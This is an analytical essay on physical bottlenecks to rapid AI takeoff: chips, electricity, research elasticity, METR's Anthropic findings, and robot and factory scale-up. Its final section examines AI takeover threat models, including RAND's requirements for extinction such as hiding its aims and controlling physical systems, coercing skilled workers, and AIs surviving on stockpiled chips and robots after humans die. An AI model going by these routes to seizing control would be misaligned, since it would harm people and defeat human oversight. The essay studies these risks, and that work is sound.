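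If growth stays on trend, 98 million units are running at the end of 2027, and they support 196 million workers. If new memory factories open a year late, so that chip sales stay at 10 million a quarter, 79 million units are running and they support 158 million workers. The workforce is only about a fifth smaller because the existing factories keep producing. On trend, 79 million units would have been running around the end of September, so a year's delay in memory puts computing capacity about three months behind by the end of 2027. The gap then widens towards a full year because later growth starts from a lower base.

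A year without new electricity would do more damage. The chips would arrive as planned but have no power to run on, and the number of AI workers would stay at 78 million. Operators could recover some of the loss by replacing old chips with new ones in the same halls. If they reached the efficiency expected of the whole stock by late 2027, the same 31 gigawatts would run 54 million units and 108 million workers.

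So a delay at the end of the line reduces computing power in the first year much more than a delay in expanding a factory at the start. The same is true of military supply. If an army's base port stops growing, the army still receives as much tonnage as before, but if a bridge behind the front is destroyed, no supplies get through.

Growing demand makes either delay more damaging. Jaime Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Some of this demand comes from AI research. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. A supply of computing power that doubles every nine months cannot keep up with that growth for long.

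### Better software on the same chips

The main reply is that researchers keep finding ways to train and run equally good models with less computing power. In the example, software that ran 2.5 times as many agents on each chip would fully offset a year without new electricity. Defenders of *AI 2027* rely on this when they say the scenario needs few new factories before superintelligence arrives.

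However, improving software also takes chips, because researchers need them to run the experiments that test their ideas. AIs could supply an enormous number of ideas without adding any chips to test them. Whether software progress would then speed up or stall depends on how well extra thinking can make up for experiments that can't be run.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions. A truck needs one driver, for example, and adding a second doesn't increase deliveries. Above 1, either input can largely replace the other, as when a farmer uses more fertiliser instead of more land. Between zero and 1, extra labour speeds progress up to a limit, and only more computing power can raise that limit.

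A standard formula shows how much this matters. If labour and computing power start out equally important,

progress = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing power^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

When the elasticity is exactly 1, this becomes the square root of labour times computing power. The table holds computing power fixed and increases research labour.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
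|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling |

All four cases look fairly similar with ten times the labour, but they differ greatly with a hundred times. Experience with the present generation of AI researchers is therefore a limited guide to what a much larger workforce could achieve.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They gathered data on the staff and computing power of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and fitted two versions of the formula. The first counts total research computing power, and its estimated elasticity was well above 1, meaning that labour and chips are good substitutes. The second assumes that researchers learn what they need only from experiments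 near the size of the latest models. Those models have grown very quickly, so a given stock of chips can run fewer and fewer such experiments. The estimated elasticity in this version was near zero.

The disagreement is thus mostly about whether small experiments are good enough. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that they often are. He points out that software progress has not slowed, even though the number of near-frontier experiments a company has the compute to run has fallen as models have grown. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, and smarter researchers choose more informative experiments and stop failing ones early. He expects a shortage of chips to slow a software-driven takeoff only in its later stages.

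His point about the falling number of experiments is good evidence against an elasticity near zero. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.8, because the companies were hiring quickly and buying more chips throughout those years. Data from four companies over a decade also cannot establish the elasticity, especially since none of them ever had a hundred times more researchers than its chips could support.

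### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI's help with the research.

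The estimate is loose, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most informed METR's conclusions. For a supply check, the most frustrating gap concerns bottlenecks. METR found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the analysis behind this finding was redacted.

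A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out in steps:

1. A model's capability depends on software and on training compute. If only software has sped up, it must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total.
2. Software progress depends on labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the elasticity is 1, labour must have risen by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
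3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labour each month. She guesses that the present figure is about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold gain, which fits, though people are poor judges of their own productivity. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) had made a more cautious estimate in July. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, and he calculated that this implied a more than twofold gain in a researcher's total output if the code was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

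If Cotra's figures are right and Anthropic's supply of chips for experiments grew only at its usual rate, an elasticity as low as 0.5 looks doubtful. At that value in the table, unlimited labour could at most double the pace of software progress, and her figures require a factor of 2 to 3. Values of 0.8 and above remain possible, including some with a ceiling nobody has yet approached.

But the number of chips used for experiments may have grown faster than usual. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips to match. His model makes progress proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour contributes 55 per cent of the speed-up and chips 45 per cent. Applying that split to the 80 per cent that METR attributes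 to AI leaves about 44 per cent for AI labour itself, consistent with his conclusion that the true share is under half.

His argument depends partly on Anthropic's incentives, which are weaker evidence than a record of what it did. Its spending supports the same conclusion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 and has been increasing the total about fourfold a year, though some of that money went to serving customers rather than to research.

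The world's supply of AI computing power grows less than fourfold a year, so Anthropic has achieved part of its fourfold annual growth by taking a larger share. It can keep doing so for some time, because Anthropic and OpenAI together used only 15 to 20 per cent of the AI computing power running at the end of 2025. Epoch calculates that if they started from 20 per cent and kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would have about 40 per cent in two and a half years and 80 per cent within five. Well before the five years were up, their supply of chips for experiments would be growing little faster than memory chip production and the electricity supply.

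## How fast could robots and factories be built?

More chips mean more AI workers, but they need people or machines to do physical work such as laying cables and tightening bolts. In AI 2027, new industrial zones are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028, but the scenario gives no parts list to support that figure. Epoch AI drew up such a list in April 2026. Its researchers asked how fast output could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs while human engineers and managers still ran the expansion.

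| Robot type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Epoch AI distrusts the growth trend for humanoid robots because it starts from a very small base and most buyers have wanted the robots for research or publicity. The trend has held so far. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that 19,100 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, which is a doubling every 6.3 months.

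Other counts for the same half-year are higher. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives over 22,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports over 40,000 from China alone, a figure from an industry body that did not disclose how it counted. PrimeBOT said in November that it had built 5,000 personal robots in two weeks, according to *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* (Zhang, 2026). That pace would come to 130,000 a year, more than any of these counts implies for the whole world, so the totals depend heavily on which machines count as humanoids.

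### What sudden demand has done before

To estimate how much a surge in demand could speed up output growth, Epoch AI compared growth before and after six earlier shocks. A growth figure of 2 means output doubled each year.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
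| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Epoch AI treats a 1.4- to 2.2-fold speedup in growth as normal. For robots, that would shorten the doubling time to 5–8 months for quadrupeds and 10–16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots. Epoch AI expects humanoid output to be about 200,000 a year at the end of 2027. If the shock came then, three years of growth at such rates would raise output to between 10 and 30 million a year.

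### Factories and gearboxes

Epoch AI separately checked whether the parts and buildings would be available, because the historical rates do not show this. Tesla's Shanghai car factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. With unlimited money, a robot factory in China might take 6 to 9 months to build, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Refitting an existing American car plant takes 6 to 10 months.

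A robot factory needs roughly a square metre of floor for each humanoid it makes in a year, about the same as a car factory needs per car. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 workers to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. These numbers are small for the world economy. The floor-space figure is uncertain because it comes from a single American factory's production target, marked down by 40 per cent.

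Parts are a tighter limit. Epoch AI divided the world's current output of each component by the number needed for one robot, assuming all of it went to robots.

| Component | Humanoids a year it could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors, precision encoders | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
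| Lead screws, ball screws | 2.5 million |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

A reducer is a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year and each humanoid in the study has six, which limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. Robots with dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers or more. Cameras, bearings and batteries would not run short even at a hundred times current robot output.

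Reducer makers can expand, since their work requires precision to micrometres but no clean rooms. Epoch AI thinks output could plausibly grow 10- to 30-fold in the three years after a demand shock. Allowing for the time needed to build factories, it estimates the yearly production the world could reach by the end of 2030. It considers 1.5 to 3 million humanoids clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Its central estimate for quadrupeds is 8 to 15 million. It also thinks 100 to 200 million drones are achievable, because workshops can assemble them without waiting for large factories.

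### A million robots a month

A million robots a month is 12 million a year. If all of them are humanoids, output has to grow 750-fold from its 2025 level, which takes 9.6 doublings. The 42 months from the middle of 2025 to the end of 2028 allow 4.4 months for each doubling. The table repeats the calculation for later starting points.

| Starting point | Yearly rate | Growth needed | Doublings | Months left | Doubling time |
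|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 16,000 | 750-fold | 9.6 | 42 | 4.4 months |
| First half of 2026, lowest count | 38,000 | 314-fold | 8.3 | 33 | 4.0 months |
| First half of 2026, highest count | 80,000 | 150-fold | 7.2 | 33 | 4.6 months |
| End of 2027, Epoch AI's projection | 200,000 | 60-fold | 5.9 | 12 | 2.0 months |

The last row is the fairest test, because the scenario's build-up starts only after superintelligence arrives in December 2027. If the present six-month trend continued, world production would reach 12 million humanoids a year around the middle of 2030.

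But the scenario's term is "robots", and by the broadest definition the world already makes about 4 million a month, nearly all of them vacuum cleaners and drones. Output of humanoids, quadrupeds and arms alone would be about 1.4 million a year at the end of 2027. It would have to grow 8.5-fold in 2028, doubling about every four months. That is less extreme, but still much faster than the historical rates from Epoch AI.

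To build 12 million humanoids, suppliers would have to make 72 million planetary reducers a year, 24 times as many as they make now. Epoch AI thinks human managers could plausibly achieve that increase in three years. *AI 2027* has its superintelligence do it in one year, with at least the first six months spent building factories. Scott Alexander assumed the same three-to-one speed advantage when he defended the scenario with the example of Ford's bomber plant.

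Car factories could help build robots, but how many they could make is disputed. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd estimates the number by weight. The world makes 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each. If half of that weight could go into robots of 80 kilograms, the same factories could make 840 million robots a year. He rounds this to a billion and thinks reaching it might take less than five years. In its slowdown ending, *AI 2027* converts a tenth of American car capacity and projects a million robots a month. Todd's method would give about 940,000 a month from that capacity, which is close to the projection but over nine times what *AI 2027*'s own estimate of one robot per car would give.

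Epoch AI's floor-space figures support the lower number. Weight is also a poor planning factor for humanoid robots because their scarce parts are small. A billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers, which is 2,000 times current output. Todd asks for better information from people in manufacturing and warns that some other input might become the bottleneck.

The later date for superintelligence in *AI 2040* makes the figure much easier to reach. If humanoid output doubled every nine months after 2027, it would be 3.2 million a year by the end of 2030. It would then reach 12 million a year by the end of 2031 if it doubled about every six months, as it does today.

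### The case for an industrial explosion

Epoch AI left out robots that build robots. That feedback is central to the idea of an industrial explosion, in which AI and robots build more factories and robots at an accelerating rate. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide the explosion into three stages.

In the first stage, AIs direct human workers through phones and sensors. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output could double if individuals worked better, triple if firms were better run, and double again if office workers moved to manual jobs, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold. This requires no new robots, but producing ten times as much would still take roughly ten times the steel and parts.

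In the second, robots do all the physical work, including making robots. Two rough calculations suggest how quickly they could double in number at first:

- The buildings and machines of American manufacturing are worth about twice the value that the sector adds in a year, so it could replace itself in two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
- A robot that works day and night, at twice the pace of an average worker, does about $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. New factories and the expense of building them in a hurry lengthen this to one or two years, and free AI labour might halve it again.

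Like the car-factory comparison in *AI 2027*, the first calculation leaves out the suppliers. Davidson and Hadshar trust the second calculation less. In their main text they conclude that the first doublings would take about a year, but their appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". Over five years, growth would be 32-fold with a one-year doubling time but only about threefold with a three-year one.

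They then expect growth to speed up. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a few times, and robots that cost half as much can multiply twice as fast. If the first doubling takes a year and the pace doubles after every three doublings, the first three take three years, the next three take 18 months and the next three take nine months. That is 512-fold growth in just over five years. They give a range of one to five doublings for each doubling of the pace, so the same growth could take about two to seven years. In the last stage, nanotechnology, the number of very small machines might double in days or weeks, as populations of fruit flies and rats do.

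Damon Binder, a physicist at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, fills the gap in the first calculation. He uses tables of what every American industry buys from every other, and assumes that robots and computers replace all workers and that factories run at emergency rates. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* estimates that this economy could at best double in about seven months using fossil fuels, or about seventeen using present-day solar panels. The one-year doubling time in *AI 2027* is therefore reasonable for an economy that already has robots that can do everything.

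### A power system that doubles in weeks

Solar power slows the model economy because today's panels take so much energy to make. Binder therefore designed a system that takes as little time as possible to generate the energy used to build it. In the version with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, each watt of average supply takes 0.9 million joules to build. A watt is a joule per second, so the system generates that energy in 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days.

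The factories that make the panels, cables and batteries also take energy to build. With *g* as the growth rate per day, Binder's calculation becomes:

10.4*g* + 154*g*² = 1

The first term is the energy used to build the power system, and the second is the energy used to build its factories. The second rises faster because most factories in a rapidly growing economy are new and have had little time to produce enough to offset the energy used to build them. The resulting growth rate is 5.4 per cent a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Including time for building and processing raises the doubling time to 16 days, and the other versions of the design range from 9 to 23 days.

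The result depends on these assumptions:

| Assumption | Basis | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Each material takes as much energy to make as it does now | Engineering data | Engineering estimate |
| Panels are plastic film of 100 grams per square metre and last one year | Thinnest layers that would do the job | Engineering estimate, untried at scale |
| Two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, capture 25% of the sunlight | Laboratory record of 28% | Engineering estimate, untried at scale |
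| Iron-air batteries return 55% of the energy put in | A key catalyst has lasted hundreds of hours and must last a year | Engineering estimate, doubtful |
| Aluminium lines carry the power at 500,000 volts | Standard practice | Existing technology |
| Factories are mostly lighter than today's and last one year | The AI model Claude sized 36 kinds of plant | Engineering estimate, unbuilt |
| Most factories take two or three weeks to build, the hottest up to five | Claude's estimates | Presupposes robots |
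| Field robots install equipment in the hours a human crew needs | Tables of human working hours | Presupposes robots |
| Labour is abundant and parts hardly wait between steps | Capable AI and robots everywhere | Presupposes robots |

The engineering estimates could be quite wrong without changing the conclusion much. With factories as heavy as today's, for example, the doubling time is 32 days. The assumptions about robots matter more, because no existing machine can do this construction work, let alone at that speed.

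The calculation is also limited to energy. In Binder's model of the present economy, making energy free shortens the doubling time from seven months to only five and a half, because machine tools and steel then limit growth. He expects mining and smelting to keep up with faster growth, but is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, whose supply chains are longer. An economy that doubles in weeks would need a similar redesign of each of those industries.

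The robot economy that spreads across the oceans in *AI 2027* depends on a doubling time much shorter than a year. In the roughly fourteen months that the scenario allows, the economy would grow to a little over twice its size if it doubled every year, and to about ten thousand times its size if it doubled every 32 days.

### American aircraft in the Second World War

AI 2027 and Todd both cite the wartime conversion of industry to show that factories can change products quickly. American factories delivered about 6,000 military planes in 1940, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944. Output grew 16-fold in four years, doubling once a year on average. In the fastest year it tripled, which is a doubling every seven months. The planes also became heavier, so the count understates the growth, but 60-fold growth in a year would still be far faster.

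Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, guessed in the comments on LessWrong's copy of *How quickly could robots scale up* that wartime production of combat aircraft had at first grown tenfold in one or two years and then doubled each year. Deliveries grew eightfold from 1940 to 1942, close to the slower version of his guess, but then by only 80 per cent and 12 per cent in the next two years. He inferred from his guess that a human-run war effort might raise humanoid production from 10,000 a year to a billion a year in five years. Todd replied that this required tenfold growth every year, which even the war economy had not quite achieved. Kokotajlo expected production to reach a billion a year within about one year if superintelligence were in charge.

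Much of what the aircraft programme needed already existed. Before Pearl Harbor, British and French orders had paid for American manufacturers to expand. The country also had the idle workers and factories that Nathan had counted on in 1940, and the world's largest car industry. Ford did not have to design a bomber, because another company, Consolidated, was already building the B-24.

Ford began building its Willow Run plant in spring 1941, completed its first bomber there about a year and a half later, and did not reach one bomber an hour until 1944. Because Willow Run was a new factory on farmland, it is better evidence about how long building new plants takes than about converting existing ones. The synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing.

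Humanoid makers today are somewhere between the two. They have factories, suppliers and fast growth, but no proven design for a robot that can replace a factory worker. The main reason to think robots could eventually beat the wartime rates is that they could help to build the next plant, which no wartime plant's products could do. They could not beat those rates in the first wave, when there would be hardly any robots to help.

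### Reliability, materials, permits and waiting

Many people in the industry doubt that robots are good enough to be worth making in such numbers. One participant in Asterisk's debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* thinks humanoids are nowhere close to being able to replace people, and that Waymo will need years to expand its driverless taxis even though the technology basically works. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, thinks companies can now build humanoids at scale and that the next test is whether the robots can work reliably and cheaply enough. According to TechNode, industrial and commercial uses made up over 70 per cent of shipments in early 2026, but the factory work Liao describes was still largely on trial lines.

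People usually reply that the hardware is nearly adequate and the software is improving. Commenters on Todd's essay point to a robot that students built from about $30,000 of parts. It can make coffee, empty a dishwasher and fold laundry when a person controls it remotely. This suggests that a clever enough AI could do a lot with clumsy hands, but a video of housework is little evidence that the robot could work night shifts for three years.

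Another commenter compared Todd's robot to a car driven twenty hours a day. In three years, such a car would cover about a million miles and might need repairs costing more than twice its price, whereas Todd allowed about the price of one robot for repairs. Kokotajlo thinks robots that wear out after a year would still be useful. But in an economy that doubles every year, half of all robots ever built are less than a year old, so a one-year life would halve the working stock.

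The Earth appears to contain plenty of the necessary materials. Davidson and Hadshar argue that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or better ways to mine. Binder calculates that matching the world's present power use of 18 terawatts would take 16 million tonnes of copper, under 2 per cent of known reserves. Iodine and caesium reserves would run out at around 100 terawatts, but seawater contains more iodine, and he expects designers could avoid caesium.

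Mining the metal fast enough is a harder problem. Miners produce a little over 20 million tonnes of copper a year, so 16 million tonnes is about nine months' output. To add that much power in a month, they would have to work about nine times as fast and sell nothing to anyone else. A shortage would affect the later stages of an explosion far more than the first robots. Todd cites an estimate that making a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's current lithium output. At that ratio, *AI 2027*'s 12 million robots would need only 12 per cent of current output.

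Permits depend on governments, and the gap between 8 months in Shanghai and two years or more in the West suggests that a determined government can save a lot of time. *AI 2027* assumes that the United States and China waive the rules in special zones because each fears the other. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, Binder argues that such competition makes restraint unstable, and that an economy with free labour could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder (2026) objected that he shows an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood". The objection is right, because nobody can predict what voters and officials will allow by calculating what robots could build.

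Some delays remain however many workers are available. Refining copper by electrolysis takes about a week, and a new furnace needs one or two weeks to heat up without cracking. Toolmakers have to finish gear-cutting machines before anyone can use them to make reducers. Builders can partly make up for these delays by starting many factories at once. If every factory in Binder's system took eight months to build, as Tesla's did in Shanghai, his formula would give a doubling time of about 40 days. But at that rate the economy would double six times while each factory was being built, so more than sixty factories would be under construction for every one in operation.

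Only an economy with an enormous surplus of builders and machines could sustain very rapid construction of robots and factories. In the first year after a breakthrough in robotics, most builders would still be human, and the first new factories would take months to produce anything.

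## Would an AI takeover need supply lines of its own?

An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world's resources against the will of humans, would take much longer if the AIs first needed robots and factories of their own. Human builders would have to put up the first factories, and people would have time to notice what was happening. Some critics of takeover scenarios therefore think that AIs would run into the same trouble as an army that outruns its railways. They usually make the case informally, but it amounts to this argument:

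1. To take over, AIs would have to get certain physical things done, such as overcoming people who resist and keeping their own computers running.
2. These require hardware, electricity, factories and access to the places where the work happens.
3. AIs would not have these at the start, or could not keep them working if human industry stopped.
4. A takeover would therefore fail, or come much later than the scenarios suggest.

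One critic supports this by pointing to how long complex hardware takes to develop and build. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. The critic expects an AI to need years to make a new kind of machine too, because it would need precision factories, particular raw materials, experimental results and practical know-how as well as intelligence. Both examples are slow peacetime programmes. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in eight months, but it already knew how to make the cars, while many scenarios have AIs produce things that nobody has ever built.

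A commenter in an online debate with Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued more broadly that a significant part of the risk people see in AI depends on the rarely stated assumption that a superintelligence would make logistics trivial. Molecular nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that build things atom by atom, would do this by letting AIs make whatever they need from nearby materials, much as an army lives off the land. If such machines are impossible, or would take a year or more of real-world experiments to develop, the AIs would have to gather chips and robots first.

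### Extinction and control

How much physical work a takeover involves depends partly on whether it has to kill everyone. In 2025, RAND studied whether an AI could do that, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

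The team examined three threats:

- **Nuclear war.** Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads between them. The team judged that this is too few to irradiate all the world's farmland, and that even the worst choice of targets would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Some people would probably survive.
- **Disease.** A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team still considered this a plausible route to extinction, but an AI would somehow have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.
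- **Climate change.** Carbon dioxide would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable, but a few hundred million tons of much stronger greenhouse gases would. That is less than the weight of plastic that people produce each year.

Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction. He lists four things it would need: the aim of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without humans. It would need the last because it would still have work to do after society had begun to collapse. The team thinks the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing.

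The result is less reassuring than the hypothesis, because the team looked at only three threats and could not rule out two of them. The hypothesis holds mainly because it contains the word "conclusively". But the quantities are useful. Producing a few hundred million tons of gas would take a chemical industry approaching the size of the plastics industry, with its own power, raw materials and staff, which an AI could not build in a few weeks.

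The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01 per cent of the population. The group argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction later by any means and at any speed, so Vermeer's four requirements would not all have to be in place on the day of the takeover.

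This is the best answer to the first premise, but 0.01 per cent is a poor planning factor. Rotterdam mattered because a German army was already in the country and could occupy it. Germany then held the Netherlands for five years with soldiers, police and trains. An AI that could do great damage but had nobody to enforce its orders would have a much weaker hold, and might have to keep proving it could strike again. But the Germans did not have to bring farmers, engineers or clerks, because the Dutch kept doing those jobs.

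### Plenty of minds, few hands

The second premise, that a takeover needs a lot of hardware, is weakest for computers. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that today's large language models will never become superintelligent, but that a different kind of AI, which learns more like the brain does, eventually will. He guesses that one such AI would need about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card to match a person's ability and speed. He thinks that would be enough even to train it, in perhaps a couple of weeks. If he is right, the world already has enough chips to run hundreds of millions of them.

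He bases this guess on his views of what the brain computes, and few people would base plans on it. But the number of AI workers does not depend on it. On the assumptions used earlier, ordinary AI chips could support some 78 million of them at the end of 2026. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a company can copy a trained AI as many times as it has room for, so a population that would take humans centuries to grow can appear in minutes. Holden Karnofsky adds, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, that even AIs only about as capable as humans might come to outnumber them and control more resources.

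Present models run mostly in large data centres, which a few companies own and could disconnect. If Byrnes's guess is right and a gaming card is enough, an AI could run in any house that has one, and he expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence. A critic who relies on the shortage of hardware therefore assumes that the AI will be of the present kind, or at least about as large.

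Robots that can do physical work are much scarcer. Byrnes expects software to stop being a problem, because a capable AI could learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours, as people do with remote controls. But the AI would still need the robots, and by the lowest count manufacturers shipped only 19,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. The shortage also affects RAND's conclusions because, according to the Existential Risk Observatory, RAND's full report treats widespread, generally capable robots as a requirement for extinction by disease.

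The group replies that an AI could hire or persuade people to do physical work. This is a good reply for ordinary jobs, since plenty of people already work for employers they have never met. It is weaker for a large project that its workers would oppose if they understood it. The critic who cited the F-35 adds that governments can freeze an AI's money and blockade any territory it controls. Political leaders also win followers partly by their presence and record, and it isn't clear that an AI could inspire the same loyalty through a screen. These obstacles wouldn't stop an AI from getting a warehouse built, but they would matter more if it needed an army.

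### If human industry stopped

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues for the third premise by supposing that everyone on Earth suddenly died. The power stations would soon fail without their operators. The group estimates that the AI's chips would last about five to seven years, and replacing them would require one of the most complicated supply chains in existence. Only a few companies can carry out each step, and much of what their engineers know has never been written down. An AI that killed everyone would therefore kill itself too, which makes little sense if it has long-term goals.

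AI Impacts argues that a superintelligence couldn't be sure it could learn to do all this itself without trying, and that people would notice an AI running a power grid or a chip factory much more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. The AI could instead keep the skilled workers alive and make them cooperate, but it would need nearly all of them, in many countries. One reader accepted that an AI would need people for at least some time and was interested in how long, but complained that the post doesn't try to see the problem as the AI would and so overlooks partial solutions. The length of time matters a great deal, because "dependent on humans" could mean two weeks or fifty years.

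Byrnes and the commenter argued about whether an AI takeover would need its own supply lines. The commenter expected the grid to collapse within days and the AI to lose all power within two weeks. Byrnes asked him to imagine that everyone had died but that one AI, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, still had a chip, a solar panel and two robots. Byrnes argued that the robots could build more robots from scrap, and that each additional chip and panel they found would run another AI. The AIs would not be able to make chips for a long while, but they would have all the time they needed. The commenter, who had assumed an AI that relied on the grid, agreed that one with its own solar power could rebuild industry, though slowly and painfully.

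The AIs in this story live on stocks, like an army that has lost its supply line. How long the chips would last is easy to estimate. Byrnes thinks carefully kept chips would survive for decades rather than five to seven years. If they fail at random and nobody makes new ones, the share still working would be:

| Years without new chips | Average life of 6 years | Average life of 20 years |
|---|---|---|
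| 5 | 43% | 78% |
| 10 | 19% | 61% |
| 20 | 4% | 37% |

Robots would run out before chips or solar panels. Even 4 per cent of the 39 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2026 would be about 1.6 million, and solar panels last about thirty years. But if present humanoids lasted a year on average, only 5 per cent of them would still work after three years. Byrnes's story therefore depends mostly on robots that can repair and build other robots from scrap, which no existing robot can do. Two such robots might be enough, whereas even a hundred thousand without that ability would only delay the point at which none still worked.

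### How many people do AIs need?

In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human dropped dead. It would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings, and eventually mine quartz, make silicon, etch chips and build power stations. The ability to do this work is not enough, because people might still be running the power stations when they died. Cotra thinks AIs might become self-sufficient within five years, and more likely than not will by early 2036.

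Cotra discussed this with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Asterisk. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. Six years before the debate, he wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The company that made them has grown a lot since, but they still aren't everywhere. He also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Cotra expects AI companies to train their systems on the industry's unwritten knowledge, because automating chip production would be so profitable, and expects the AIs to work out the rest by trial and error.

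Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the present AI population, and Lee thinks even a society run by AIs would need about that many. Neither has done a detailed count, but we can use the figure to estimate roughly how many robots could replace those people. Suppose 30 million people each work 40 hours a week. A robot that works at the same pace for 120 hours a week does the work of three people, so 10 million robots would be enough. Epoch AI considers it plausible that 5 to 10 million humanoids a year could be produced three years after a breakthrough in robotics. At that rate, producing 10 million would take another year or two.

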